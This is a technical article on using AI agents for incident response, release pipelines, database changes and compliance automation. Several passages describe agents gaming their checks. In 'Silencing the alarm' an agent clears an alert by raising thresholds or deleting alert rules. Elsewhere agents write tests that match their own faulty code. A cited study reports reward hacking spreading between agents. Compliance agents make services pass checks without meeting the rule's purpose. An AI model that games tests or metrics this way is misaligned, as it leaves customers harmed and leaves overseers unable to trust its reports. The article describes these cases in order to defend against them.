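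How long the agent should wait after an action depends on the action and the measurement. If the alert uses a five-minute average, the agent has to wait at least that long for the old, slow payments to drop out of it. After a restart, the agent can learn little from speed alone until memory fills again, but it doesn't have to wait the full 50 minutes. At two percentage points a minute, memory use rises by ten points in five minutes, which is enough to predict the next failure. Memory use often rises in a program's first few minutes anyway, so the agent should compare the rise with the old version's after a normal start.

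Each new attempt at a fix should be based on a new explanation or new evidence. A second restart is justified only to gain time while the agent or an engineer prepares a different fix.

The agent should stop its attempts and escalate at once if an undo fails, if more users are affected than before, if the measurements it needs are missing, or if the only remaining fix is one it may not carry out alone. A long investigation is also a weak warning sign. In Lu and colleagues' study, failed diagnoses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 38 rounds of queries and successful ones about 31, a difference too small for the number of rounds to serve as a cut-off by itself.

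An engineer who has just woken up to take over an incident needs the agent's findings and a short list of the agent's changes that are still in place. Without that list, the engineer can mistake an extra server or a half-finished rollback for part of the original fault.

### Agents that fix live systems

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't say how many it fixed. It still needs approval for critical operations, so many of those runs may have ended in a proposal. Google has published a clearer result for a tool that only suggests a probable cause and how to verify it. In a controlled comparison, the tool shortened the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. The gain may be modest because an engineer still has to wake up, read the suggestion and act on it.

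Microsoft's network system goes further, within narrower bounds. Malik describes four agents that handle an incident in turn. The intake agent classifies the incident, adds information about its history and the surrounding network, and decides whether the system can handle it. The planning agent picks the most likely cause and writes a plan that includes tests for success and conditions for stopping. The execution agent locks the devices and carries out the steps one at a time, and the verification agent runs the follow-up checks and any automatic rollback. If any agent doesn't respond in time, the software escalates to a person.

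Most usefully, the plan sets the tests for success before the agent makes its first change. For the payment service, it might require 99.9% of payments to succeed and memory to stay level for ten minutes. If the agent chose its tests afterwards, it could pick whichever measurement happened to have improved.

The agents follow playbooks. The system derives these from watching engineers and checks them against past incidents. This approach suits faults that recur often. Several separate runs of a model must agree on any critical decision, and the system calls in a person when an incident looks unlike earlier ones.

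Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person, in minutes instead of hours. As with his 5% figure for unnecessary fixes, he gives no incident counts, so readers outside Microsoft can't tell how precise the 90% is or what share of all incidents these categories cover. If they made up a fifth of all incidents, for example, the system would resolve about 18% of the total. That could still spare engineers many nights, but a buyer who expected it to resolve 90% of all their company's incidents would be disappointed. Incidents that involve both the network and another system remain difficult, and the payment outage could easily become one.

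Some specialists would give agents only read access during incidents. Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, quotes one of them, Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs. She argues that any write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous, and that engineers in a confusing incident shouldn't also have to undo an agent's strange decision. Her argument is strong against an agent with free use of the command line, but weaker against one that can only use a gateway to restore the previous day's version of one service, which is both useful and fairly safe. Read-only access is probably still the right choice for an unfamiliar incident.

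### Silencing the alarm

An agent told to clear an alert can do so without helping customers. It could raise the memory alert's threshold or switch the alert off. It could also lengthen checkout's timeout, so that requests that would have failed succeed very slowly instead. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, since each step does what the instruction literally asks.

An agent that could delete alert rules could lower the severity score in STRATUS, and so satisfy a formal safety rule, without fixing the fault. Suppose there are three alerts, one broken service commitment and two unhealthy machines, each with a weight of 1, for a score of 6. If the agent deleted the three alert rules, the score would fall to 3 and the change would count as an improvement, but payments would still fail as before.

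Chen and colleagues guard against false success with a separate test for when to stop. The alert must have cleared, users' requests must succeed, and the system's components must be healthy. They require all three because they treat each as weak evidence. The test of users' requests matters most because it is the hardest to pass without restoring the service.

For payments, two measures work well together. One is the test payments from outside the company's network, which also help to confirm alarms. The other is the number of real payments customers complete, compared with the same hour in earlier weeks. The percentage of requests that succeed is not enough by itself. If the agent blocked half the customers from reaching the service, the remaining requests and the test payments might all succeed, but the number of completed payments would still fall by half.

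The agent must have no way to change these measures. Its login shouldn't be able to edit the SLO definition, the stored results or the program that sends the test payments, and the gateway should refuse any request to do so. A second agent that verifies the fix adds little protection if it reads numbers that the first one can alter.

Sometimes the alert is wrong, and raising its threshold is the correct fix. The agent can propose that change for a person to review the next day, but the change shouldn't count as resolving the current incident. Test payments should take the same route as customers' payments. Otherwise, an agent could restore the test route while customers are still waiting.

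## Moving a build from testing to all users

The payment outage began when the company released a version whose cache had no size limit. A rollback can limit the damage from such a release, but it is better to catch the fault while only a few customers use the new version.

Companies automated most of this work before language-model agents existed. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, AWS (2021) reprinted an engineer's account of how Amazon releases software. A colleague reviews each change before it joins the shared code. Software then builds, tests and deploys the program, with no further human review required and usually nobody watching. An agent is therefore worth adding only where it can judge something that this kind of pipeline can't.

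### From the first tests to everyone

A build is a version of a program, packaged to run. It passes through a series of gates before it reaches customers, and fixed rules can handle most of the checking at these gates.

| Stage | Evidence that lets the build pass | What an agent can judge | What stops the build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Every required test succeeds | Whether the tests miss an important case | A failed test |
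| Signed build | The package matches the one the build system signed | Nothing, since this is an exact comparison | A mismatch |
| Staging | Complete payments succeed, with old and new versions side by side | Whether the change depends on something staging can't imitate | A failed payment, an alarm, or data the old version misreads |
| Canary release | Errors and delays are no worse than in a control group | Whether a rare new error is serious, or the trial should last longer | A statistical limit, a missed SLO, or missing data |
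| Wider stages | The same results with more traffic, and enough capacity in shared systems | Whether the release or the site is causing a problem | The same limits, applied to each site |
| Everyone | The SLO is met and memory stays level for days | Whether a later complaint traces back to this release | A rollback, or switching the feature off |

The first tests use stand-ins for the database and the bank. They finish in seconds, too soon for a memory leak to matter, but they can easily imitate a rare event such as a bank reply that never arrives. The build system then signs the package, and every later stage deploys that same package. Machines can use the signature to refuse an altered package, but not to check that the program works.

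Staging is a copy of production without real customers. AWS gives its last staging environment the same alarms as production. Payments are hard to rehearse in staging because, as Google's *Canarying Releases* warns, artificial traffic sent to a billing system could charge real cards. A company can substitute a simulated bank, but then it first encounters the real bank's delays and odd replies in production.

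A canary release sends a small share of real traffic to the new version. If the new version does well, the pipeline deploys it in increasingly large waves. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends this approach as a balance between safety and speed. According to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, Amazon typically waits at least an hour after the first machine, 12 hours after the first wave of regions, and two to four hours after each later wave.

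A pipeline also has to check that a machine is ready before updating the next one. In September 2026, a Microsoft update restarted network gateways that work in redundant pairs. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), its software marked the first gateway healthy before that gateway had recovered its routing settings. The update moved on to the second, and some customers lost their connection because neither gateway could route traffic.

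### Where an agent's judgement helps

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that runs entirely on fixed rules. The software promotes a build that meets every threshold and rejects a build that misses any threshold badly. It holds borderline builds for engineers to examine.

An agent could investigate those borderline cases first. It could also find problems too rare to cross any threshold. Suppose that in three of every 10,000 payments, the service charges the card but cannot save the record, and logs this as a new error message. These errors won't noticeably change the failure rate, but an agent can understand the message and stop the release. It might also read in the release notes that the new version adds a cache, and extend the trial until memory use levels off.

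The agent should be free to stop or delay a release, but fixed rules should decide whether the release may advance. Stopping a release wrongly usually just delays it, while advancing one wrongly exposes more customers to a fault. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes a similar design. The agent submits an action with its evidence and a confidence score, and separate software automatically approves a rollback if the score is above 0.8 and the release is still a canary. Other proposals need a person's approval or are refused. Agents' confidence scores are unreliable, but that matters little here because an unnecessary canary rollback does little harm. Deployments go through the action gateway, with the same narrow permissions as any other change.

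Delaying a release that contains a security fix can also do harm. An agent's hold on a release should therefore expire after a set time, and a person should then decide whether to proceed.

### How much traffic a canary needs

Suppose a company sends 5% of its traffic to the new version and compares the rate of failed payments with that of a control group, an equal number of machines that run the old version and receive another 5%. It should restart both groups at the same time, so that both begin with empty memory. Google advises against the simpler method of comparing errors before and after the release, because traffic changes over time and a Monday release would be judged partly on the difference between Monday and Sunday.

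The statistical test has two settings. With 5% significance, a harmless release has a 5% chance of differing from the control group by luck alone. With 80% power, the test detects a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. Each group then needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

requests, where *p*₁ is the old error rate and *p*₂ the higher rate that the company wants to detect. The factor 7.85 comes from the two settings. For a rise from 1% to 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0016, or about 280 requests.

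| Rise in errors | Requests per group | Time at 50 requests a second per group | Time at one request every two seconds per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 5% | 280 | 6 seconds | 9 minutes |
| From 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 | 14 minutes | About a day |

Detecting the smaller rise takes about 150 times as many requests because the formula divides by the square of the difference. On a low-traffic service, the canary has to run longer or receive a larger share of the traffic; otherwise, it will catch only large faults.

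Six seconds is too short in practice, even for a busy service, because the first few hundred requests may not include every kind of payment. Retries also distort the error count. If checkout sends one failing payment three times, the canary records three errors, so the software should count payments instead of requests.

The company has to measure the two versions separately. A canary that gets 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation.

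The time of day also matters. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary at four in the morning can miss them. Releasing widely at a busy hour is also risky. On 29 September 2026, a Microsoft deployment in Sweden cleared a service's caches at peak time. Together with two existing defects, this raised the load on another service to about 20 times its normal level, and customers had trouble with Azure's AI services for almost six hours. A sensible compromise is to keep the canary small through a busy period and widen the release when traffic is lower.

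### Why checking repeatedly raises false alarms

Repeating a test every few seconds and stopping the release at the first bad result raises the risk of false alarms, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a fault. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 releases at Netflix in which the two versions were identical. When they ran two standard tests at 5% significance after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs, the tests raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the 100 simulations.

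Lindon and colleagues recommend sequential tests, which require stronger evidence so that the total chance of a false alarm stays below the limit however often the software checks. Their sequential test raised no false alarms in the same simulations. On two real releases, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing and 65 seconds to detect an increase in the delay before videos start. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. However, a sequential test usually needs more data to detect a small difference than a single test at a well-chosen time.

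An agent can also raise false alarms by looking at many measurements. If it runs a 5% test on each of twelve independent measurements, a harmless release has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of failing at least one. The pipeline should set the measurements and the test before the release begins, and treat anything else the agent notices as a reason to investigate.

Repeating a failed canary causes the opposite error. A test with 80% power lets a faulty release through 20% of the time. If an agent may try the same release three times and needs only one pass, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. A failed release should need a new explanation or a new build before it gets another trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that update themselves. Any version that changes during a canary counts as a new candidate unless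 a separate procedure covers such changes. The paper also requires each canary to have a stated stopping condition and a named authority that can stop it.

### What "validated" means

A validated release has passed certain tests and shown no detectable increase in errors over a certain number of requests, but it may still contain a serious fault. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. That is a large benefit, but the other three-quarters would still occur.

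Slow memory leaks are easy to miss. If the payment service's memory use rises by two percentage points a minute, a 14-minute canary ends with memory use up 28 points and no failed payments, so a test that measured only errors would pass the build. At two points an hour, the leak would take two days to stop the service. Daily releases could hide this leak, because each one restarts the program and empties its memory. The service might then fail only when releases pause, such as over a holiday.

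Corrupted data may not affect any performance measurement. A service can record the wrong amount for a payment while responding quickly and returning no errors. The company can find the mistake by comparing its records with the bank's each night, but the canary may have ended by then.

A canary can also miss a rare case. If a fault affects one payment in 100,000, a canary that handles 43,000 payments has only about a 35% chance of including at least one affected payment. Google had such a fault in 2025, as ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports. New code passed a region-by-region rollout because nothing ran the faulty part. Two weeks later, somebody added a policy with blank fields, which triggered that code and crashed the service. Willison (2025) quotes Google's statement that the policy data had spread worldwide "within seconds". Google needed to release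 the data in stages, as it had done with the code.

Some faults appear only after the health checks have finished. Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications, failed worldwide on 29 October 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a bad configuration passed the health checks at every stage because the crash came during a later clean-up step. By then the pipeline had also saved the configuration as the "last known good" copy, which it would use for a rollback. Microsoft changed the servers to finish all processing before they report success, which reveals such faults within ten seconds. It also added an isolated process on each server that loads a new configuration before the processes that handle customers' traffic do. Other operators can keep several old versions so that one bad release can't replace the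 only fallback.

It would help if every pipeline reported how many requests the canary handled, how long it ran, and the smallest rise in errors it could have detected. A person or an agent who reads only "validated" can't tell whether the trial lasted six seconds or a day.

### When a rollback removes too much

Suppose the company discovers after two days that a release has been recording some payments wrongly. If engineers merge ten changes a day, a rollback removes 20 changes. If one change in 50 is a security fix, the rollback has a 33% chance of removing at least one. Google reports a target of four times as many changes with AI-assisted development. At that rate, the rollback removes 80 changes, and the chance rises to 80%.

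Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem", after the pull requests in which programmers submit changes. The easiest solution is to switch off the faulty feature with a flag. AWS's *Implement change* also describes using flags to release features. A company deploys the new code with its feature off, then turns it on for a growing share of customers. Google said that with a flag, it would have caught the fault that caused its June 2025 outage while the code was still in staging.

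Flags only work for features that somebody put behind one, so they may not help with a faulty upgrade to a shared software library. They also multiply the combinations to test, so ten on/off flags have 1,024 possible settings. And changing a flag is a change to production. In May 2025, a configuration change at Google mistakenly disabled a flag, and Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) records 8 hours and 42 minutes of trouble with virtual machines. AWS sends flag changes through a separate pipeline with the same safeguards as new code. An agent could still be allowed to switch a feature off quickly, provided the company has recently tested the service with that feature off.

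Without a flag, an agent can fix forward, which means releasing a small patch on top of the current version. The patch may only reverse the faulty change, though this is harder if later changes depend on it. Either way, the patched version is a new build that needs its own tests and canary. For a busy service, even a canary that can detect a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes 14 minutes, and the company can usually wait that long if it has already limited the damage. Urgent security patches involve the same choice between speed and checking.

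Google also advises running only one canary at a time, so a service with one-hour canaries can release at most 24 versions a day. If programmers produce more changes than that, releases have to combine them, and each rollback removes more. Google wants to replace fixed waiting times with automated checks of production, so that the pace of a release depends on the evidence. With this approach, which it calls adaptive progressive rollouts, a busy service could finish its canary much sooner than a quiet one. Google says it still needs to build this and reports no results. Some faults depend on time instead of traffic, so a company that shortens its canaries should keep measuring memory and comparing payment records after the release has reached everyone.

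### Changing a database without losing the way back

A rollback returns the program to its old version but leaves the data as the new version wrote it. Suppose the old payment service stores amounts in dollars, and the new one stores cents in the same column. For a payment of $12.50, the canary writes 1250. The old servers use the same database, so if one of them refunds the payment, it sends the customer $1,250. Rolling back makes this worse because every server then misreads the new rows. It is also impossible to tell from the number 1250 which version wrote it.

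AWS runs old and new versions side by side in staging to find data that the old one can't read. But the old version in this example reads 1250 without an error, so the test also has to check the refund amount.

Engineers can avoid the problem with a method called expand-then-contract, which adds the new format before removing the old one:

1. Add an empty column for cents, which the old version ignores.
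2. Release a version that writes both columns but still reads dollars.
3. Once every server runs that version, fill in the cents for older payments and check that the two columns agree in every row.
4. Release a version that reads cents but still writes both columns.
5. After a few weeks, release a version that uses only cents.
6. Delete the dollar column.

Through step 4, the company can return to the preceding version because both columns are up to date. After step 5, it can go back only to the version from step 4, because earlier versions need dollar amounts, which the newest payments lack. The company can reverse the deletion in step 6 only by restoring a backup, but nothing urgent depends on that deletion, so a person can approve it during working hours.

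When a release replaces a database column, an agent can help find everything else that reads the old one, such as another team's monthly report. It should search the code as well as recent database queries, because a report that runs once a quarter may not appear in a month of logs. Filling in the new column for existing rows can also slow the database for customers, so the agent should work in small batches and pause when response times rise.

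### From an alert to a proposed change

Agents increasingly write the changes that enter these pipelines. *Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes how one team at LaunchDarkly, which sells feature-flag software, uses three agents to turn an alert into a proposed code change.

The triage agent reads the logs and decides whether the alert describes a real, fixable problem. If it has at least medium confidence, it writes a plan and opens a ticket. The validator agent checks the plan against the original alert and can approve, rewrite or reject it. The implementation agent then makes the change, opens a pull request and asks the on-call engineer to review it. It runs on a cheaper model than the other two agents because they have already made the difficult decisions.

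Passing work between the agents was harder than getting any one of them to do its job. At first, an agent started the next one by adding an emoji to a chat message. This signal often failed, and there was no record of where the work had stopped. The team now keeps each job's state in its ticket, so a failed step is visible and the software can retry it.

Five alerts about one error could also produce five nearly identical changes. The software now builds a key from the stable parts of each failure, such as the service, the environment and the error without its changing details. All three agents check whether work with the same key already exists. The team also separates tickets that a person has declined from those still waiting for review, because otherwise the software could ignore a recurring fault that nobody has examined yet.

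The on-call engineer still reviews the code, which is especially important because the validator checks the plan before any code exists. People also handle fixes that are ambiguous, unsafe or recurring, and plans that would change code outside the agents' permitted repositories. Salem gives no figures for how many alerts led to a merged change or how many of those changes worked, so it is hard to know how much labour the agents save. The pull requests appear under the name of the person who authorised the connection to GitHub, the service that hosts the code, which makes it harder to trace which changes an agent wrote.

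### Why the author should not write the tests

An agent that misunderstands a task can write the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests. Suppose it writes a refund function that leaves out sales tax. When asked for tests, it may read its own code, conclude that refunds exclude tax, and write a test that requires the wrong amount. The build then passes, and the test will fail if anyone later corrects the function.

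*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites* (2026) names this as a major reason models find fewer bugs when they write tests from faulty code. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), models that wrote tests after faulty code detected 14% of faults, significantly fewer than when they wrote tests independently.

Google therefore keeps the agent that writes code strictly separate from the agents that define its tests or review it. Engineers approve a detailed specification before any code exists, so the testing agent can work from the specification instead of the program. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that describing the intended behaviour improved the tests that models wrote for short Python functions but did not make them reliable, so people still had to check the expected answers. For the payment service, an engineer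 could focus this checking on a few dozen cases where a mistake would cost customers money, such as refunds and repeated charges.

Agents that share their work can also learn from one another to cheat on tests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents built on an OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw, 59 of 172 of these agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

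A company can keep such tests outside the shared code and run them only at the gate. The gate should report which behaviour failed but not the expected answer, and it should limit attempts, or an agent could work out the answers by trial and error.

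## Responding when a standard or rule changes

A payment service can start breaking a rule when the rule changes, even if nobody has touched the service. If a new requirement takes effect overnight, several hundred systems may need a new setting by morning. FedRAMP, the US programme that sets security rules for the cloud services federal agencies use, long relied on written documents and one-off assessments. Teuscher (2025), an engineer who took part in FedRAMP's pilot of a newer approach, writes in the field report *Automating the RMF* that the manual method struggled to keep pace with modern cloud systems.

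### From a new text to a changed system

Suppose the payment company also collects fees for a federal agency, so that FedRAMP's rules apply to it. Seven steps lead from a change in those rules to a change in its systems. In the table, policy as code means rules written so that a machine can check a system against them, and drift means a gap between how a system is configured and how it should be.

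| Step | Example: a new rule on keeping logs | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | Software compares today's rules with yesterday's copy | Mechanical |
| Decide whether it applies | Somebody works out which services handle the agency's data | Interpretation |
| Write testable requirements | "Keep adequate logs" becomes "keep these events for 12 months" | Interpretation |
| Write policy as code | A program reads each service's settings and returns pass or fail | Mechanical, if the requirement is exact |
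| Find drift | The program runs on every service | Mechanical |
| Fix it | The company changes the setting, in stages | Mechanical, unless the fix could break something |
| Keep evidence | Software stores each result with the time and the version of the rule | Mechanical |

Changes are easy to detect when the rules are published as data. FedRAMP (2026) publishes its rules in JSON, a machine-readable format, and also as text meant for AI agents. A program can catch every edit by comparing versions, but a simple comparison can't determine which edits matter. On 8 October 2026, FedRAMP changed one "must" to "should", so services in Class B, its level for low-risk systems, no longer have to supply historical measurements. Later that month it reordered a whole sentence about suppliers and noted in *Key Security Indicators* (2026) that the meaning was the same. A simple text comparison would rank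 the second edit as the bigger one. Language models are good at sorting such edits, and a mistake does little harm if a person also skims the list.

Deadlines also need monitoring because they can change. In March 2026, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) gave June 2027 as the expected date for services with the older type of certification to adopt a new process for handling security flaws. Then the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an order about flaws in federal systems, and six days later FedRAMP moved the deadline for its new rules to 7 December 2026. A company still planning for June 2027 would miss the new deadline by almost six months.

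Whether a rule applies often depends on contracts or likelihood. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that companies must now report an incident if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data. If an intruder breaks into a neighbouring service, an agent can gather the facts, but somebody has to judge what "likely" means.

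A rule change can make 300 services fail a check on the same morning, whereas ordinary drift tends to appear one system at a time. If an agent treats the 300 failures as separate faults, it could restart many of the company's services at once. It should treat them as one job and release the fix in stages, as it would a new version of a program.

The agent also has to make the fix in the company's code, because if it only edits a running server, the next deployment will restore the old setting. FedRAMP asks companies to redeploy from version-controlled files, where reasonable, instead of modifying machines directly. It lists automatic enforcement of the intended configuration as optional. Enforcement software should check the record of actions in progress before it corrects anything. Otherwise, if an agent has drained site A during an incident, the software may treat the missing site as drift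 and put it back.

### Renewing 10,000 certificates

A website certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining, and all four browser makers that voted supported the change. The limit falls in steps, which Helme lists in *Shorter certificates are coming*. A company with 10,000 certificates needs 10,000 × 365 ÷ (life in days) renewals a year.

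| Certificates issued from | Maximum life | Renewals a year at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | About 9,200 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | About 18,300 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 36,500 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 77,700 |

The actual number of renewals will be higher than 77,700 a year, because sensible companies renew certificates before the last day. A company that renews after two-thirds of a certificate's life will make about 116,000 renewals a year. At 15 minutes each, even 77,700 renewals would take more than 19,000 hours by hand, roughly a year's work for ten people.

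The Forum's main reason is that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue. The domain may have a new owner since then, and the systems for cancelling certificates early are unreliable. The Forum is also cutting how long an issuer may reuse a customer's proof of controlling a domain, from 398 days to 10, so nearly every renewal will need a new proof.

The company's software requests a certificate through a fixed protocol called ACME. The issuer replies with a random token, which the software places on the website or in the domain's DNS records. Finding the token there confirms that the applicant controls the domain, so the issuer signs the certificate. The software then installs the certificate and reloads the server. A separate program should then connect from outside and check which certificate visitors receive, since a server can keep using the old one long after the new one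 arrives.

Each of these steps has one right answer, so a language model would only add cost and variation. A model that got one renewal in a thousand wrong would make about 78 mistakes a year. An agent is more useful for finding certificates that nobody registered and for investigating failed renewals, where, for example, a firewall change may have blocked the token. If a certificate lasts 47 days and renewal is attempted two-thirds of the way through, the company has about 16 days to find the cause before the certificate expires.

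Even this mechanical case requires one judgement about which limit applies. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) warns staff of a 90-day limit from 31 December 2026, because of how the university's supplier is applying a Google Chrome policy. Software that followed only the Forum's schedule would use a 200-day limit until March 2027. The Forum's rules cover only certificates for servers reachable over the internet, so a company's internal certificates may have different limits.

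Operators should also be able to replace all their certificates quickly. The Forum already requires issuers to cancel certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances. Replacing 10,000 certificates in that time means about seven a minute, which is easy for software but worth rehearsing on a few hundred first.

### Deciding what "appropriate" logging means

Rules about logs are much harder to automate. In May 2026, the White House budget office replaced its detailed 2021 instructions on which logs federal agencies must keep. The new memo, quoted by CyberScoop, says some of the old requirements were neither feasible nor cost-effective and tells agencies to take a "risk-based, prioritized logging approach". Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that each agency's security chief must submit a new logging plan. According to PubKGroup, the memo also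 covers systems that contractors run for an agency, so it may well apply to the payment company.

Part of it is easy to turn into code. PubKGroup reports that logs must stay searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve, which becomes

searchable ≥ 6 months and retrievable ≥ 12 months

A program can test that on every service each night, but it can't work out which events should be logged. An agent can draft an answer from the memo, the company's list of services and its past incidents. Suppose the agent proposes logging failed logins, refunds and permission changes, but leaves out successful reads of payment records because there are so many. Months later, an intruder gets in with a stolen password. The company can see the login but not which customers' records the intruder opened, so it may have to warn every customer. Turning on the missing logs then won't show what was read earlier.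 Logging everything is no better, because full copies of payment requests could put card numbers into files that hundreds of engineers can read.

A wrong interpretation can do more damage when one agent writes it for every service. Suppose the company has 400 services. If each team interprets the rule for its own service with a 5% chance of error, about 20 services end up with poor logs. If one agent interprets the rule for all of them with the same chance of error, the expected number of wrong services is still 20, but there is a 95% chance that every service is right and a 5% chance that all 400 are wrong, with no correct service to compare them with.

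A person who knows the business should therefore approve the interpretation, and software should apply it without further approval. The reviewer then makes one decision per rule instead of 400, and can consider it carefully during the day rather than handle a stream of approvals at night. FedRAMP's indicators make this easier because they call for the company to list the systems and types of event it logs, and to keep that list under review. The list records the interpretation in one place, where an auditor can challenge it.

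### Passing the check without meeting its purpose

Automated compliance fails mainly when a system passes the check but still doesn't do what the rule is for. If the coded rule is "logging is switched on", an agent told to make every service pass can switch on the setting for a service whose disk is full. The dashboard turns green, but the service still records nothing. The agent could also mark awkward services as exempt. This is the same problem as an agent that clears an alert by raising its threshold, except that missing logs don't prompt complaints the way failed payments do.

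FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) separates verification, which is checking whether a measure is appropriate for the rule, from validation, which is checking whether it is in place and working as intended. A single pass mark does not distinguish the two. The service with the full disk fails validation. A service that reliably records the wrong events passes validation but fails verification, and extra monitoring will not reveal the problem.

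The best remedy is to test the rule before applying it to real systems. The company sets up small systems that it knows to be compliant or non-compliant and runs the rule on each.

| Test system | Right answer | Result of "logging is switched on" |
|---|---|---|
| Logs arrive and remain for 12 months | Pass | Pass |
| Logging is on but the disk is full | Fail | Pass |
| Software deletes the logs after seven days | Fail | Pass |
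| Anyone who runs the service can delete its logs | Fail | Pass |
| Logs arrive through a different approved tool | Pass | Fail |

The rule is wrong about four of the five. The last row matters because an agent that tries to fix a healthy service may break its logging, and because engineers soon ignore a rule that repeatedly produces false positives.

A stronger rule requires a program to cause an event and check that it was logged. The program tries to log in with a false password, waits five minutes and searches the central log for the attempt. This catches a full disk, a broken network connection or a misspelt setting without anyone having to anticipate them. It doesn't show that the logs will still exist in a year, so the company also needs a retention check.

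Variety among the bad examples matters more than their number. A rule that catches 20 out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of real failures, and that assumes the examples resemble real ones. Twenty copies of the same fault show almost nothing about whether the rule catches other faults. Someone who didn't write the rule should choose the examples, for the same reason that an agent shouldn't write the tests for its own code. The company should rerun all the examples whenever anyone edits the rule.

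Published tests of compliance agents give another reason for caution. ITBench, which Jha and colleagues released in 2025, includes tasks from the work of a chief information security officer, such as turning a written security requirement into a check that software can run. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* cites an early success rate of 25.2% on these tasks, compared with 13.8% on incident tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what a current agent can do. A company can get a better estimate by giving its own agent ten requirements that its engineers have already turned into code, then running the agent's checks on the same good and bad systems.

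### Evidence that a machine can read

An auditor needs to see that the company followed a rule all year, not only on the day of the visit. OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is the US standards agency NIST's format for this. Elevate's *OSCAL* describes it as a standard for documenting, implementing and assessing security controls in machine-readable form. (A control is a single security requirement.)

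OSCAL splits the paperwork into linked files. For log retention, a catalogue holds the text of the control, with an identifier and a blank for the retention period. A profile selects the controls for a certain kind of system and fills in the blank, say with 12 months. The company's security plan states how the payment service meets the control, and a results file records what an assessor found. All of these files use the same identifier, so if the period changes to 18 months, a program can list every plan that depends on it within seconds. With ordinary documents, this would take a person days. OSCAL doesn't settle what a vague word like "appropriate" means in a rule, or check that the statements in the files are true.

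FedRAMP worked with NIST on OSCAL in 2018, received the first OSCAL submissions in 2022, and shut down its own OSCAL effort in 2025, according to the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026). FedRAMP now leaves OSCAL tools to industry, names the OSCAL Foundation as a partner, and won't dictate the underlying structure of partners' templates. It has its own lightweight JSON formats for the information it requires. A vendor's claim to "support OSCAL" therefore doesn't show that its output meets FedRAMP's current rules.

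Those rules took effect in stages from the summer of 2026. They cover Rev5 certifications, which are built on NIST's long catalogue of controls, and the newer 20x certifications, which use a shorter set of security outcomes called Key Security Indicators. For both, the company must keep a Security Decision Record in JSON and in a human-readable form. The record explains how the company follows each rule, shows that the method is appropriate and working, and includes an independent check of both. Companies with 20x certifications must also show that their automation is accurate and sufficient, or that a measure doesn't need automation.

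In Class C, formerly called "moderate", a 20x company must supply a 30-day summary of the measurements for each indicator, a summary covering up to a year, and all available daily values for that year. The daily values are the most useful because they show whether a company switched on its logs only a week before the audit, and whether an agent keeps fixing a setting that something else keeps changing back.

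The early 2026 version of FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required companies to check their machines at least once every three or seven days, depending on the level. A bad setting that appears just after a weekly check can last a week, so a company whose agents make dozens of changes a day would want to check hourly.

A program with fixed steps should produce the evidence, not the agent that made the fix, because an agent's summary may describe what it meant to do rather than what it did. FedRAMP encourages holders of the higher Rev5 classes to use "machine-generated deterministic telemetry", meaning measurements produced the same way every time. The evidence program needs its own login and storage that the agent can't edit, and it should record failures as well as passes. FedRAMP holds the company responsible for the accuracy of everything it submits, including information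 from external tools, so the company is still responsible for errors in anything the agent wrote.

### Patching in three days

Some changes require a response within days. A CISA order (2026) requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allows them to defer the rest. It ranks flaws by four criteria: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. If a flaw meets all four, CyberScoop reports, agencies have three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

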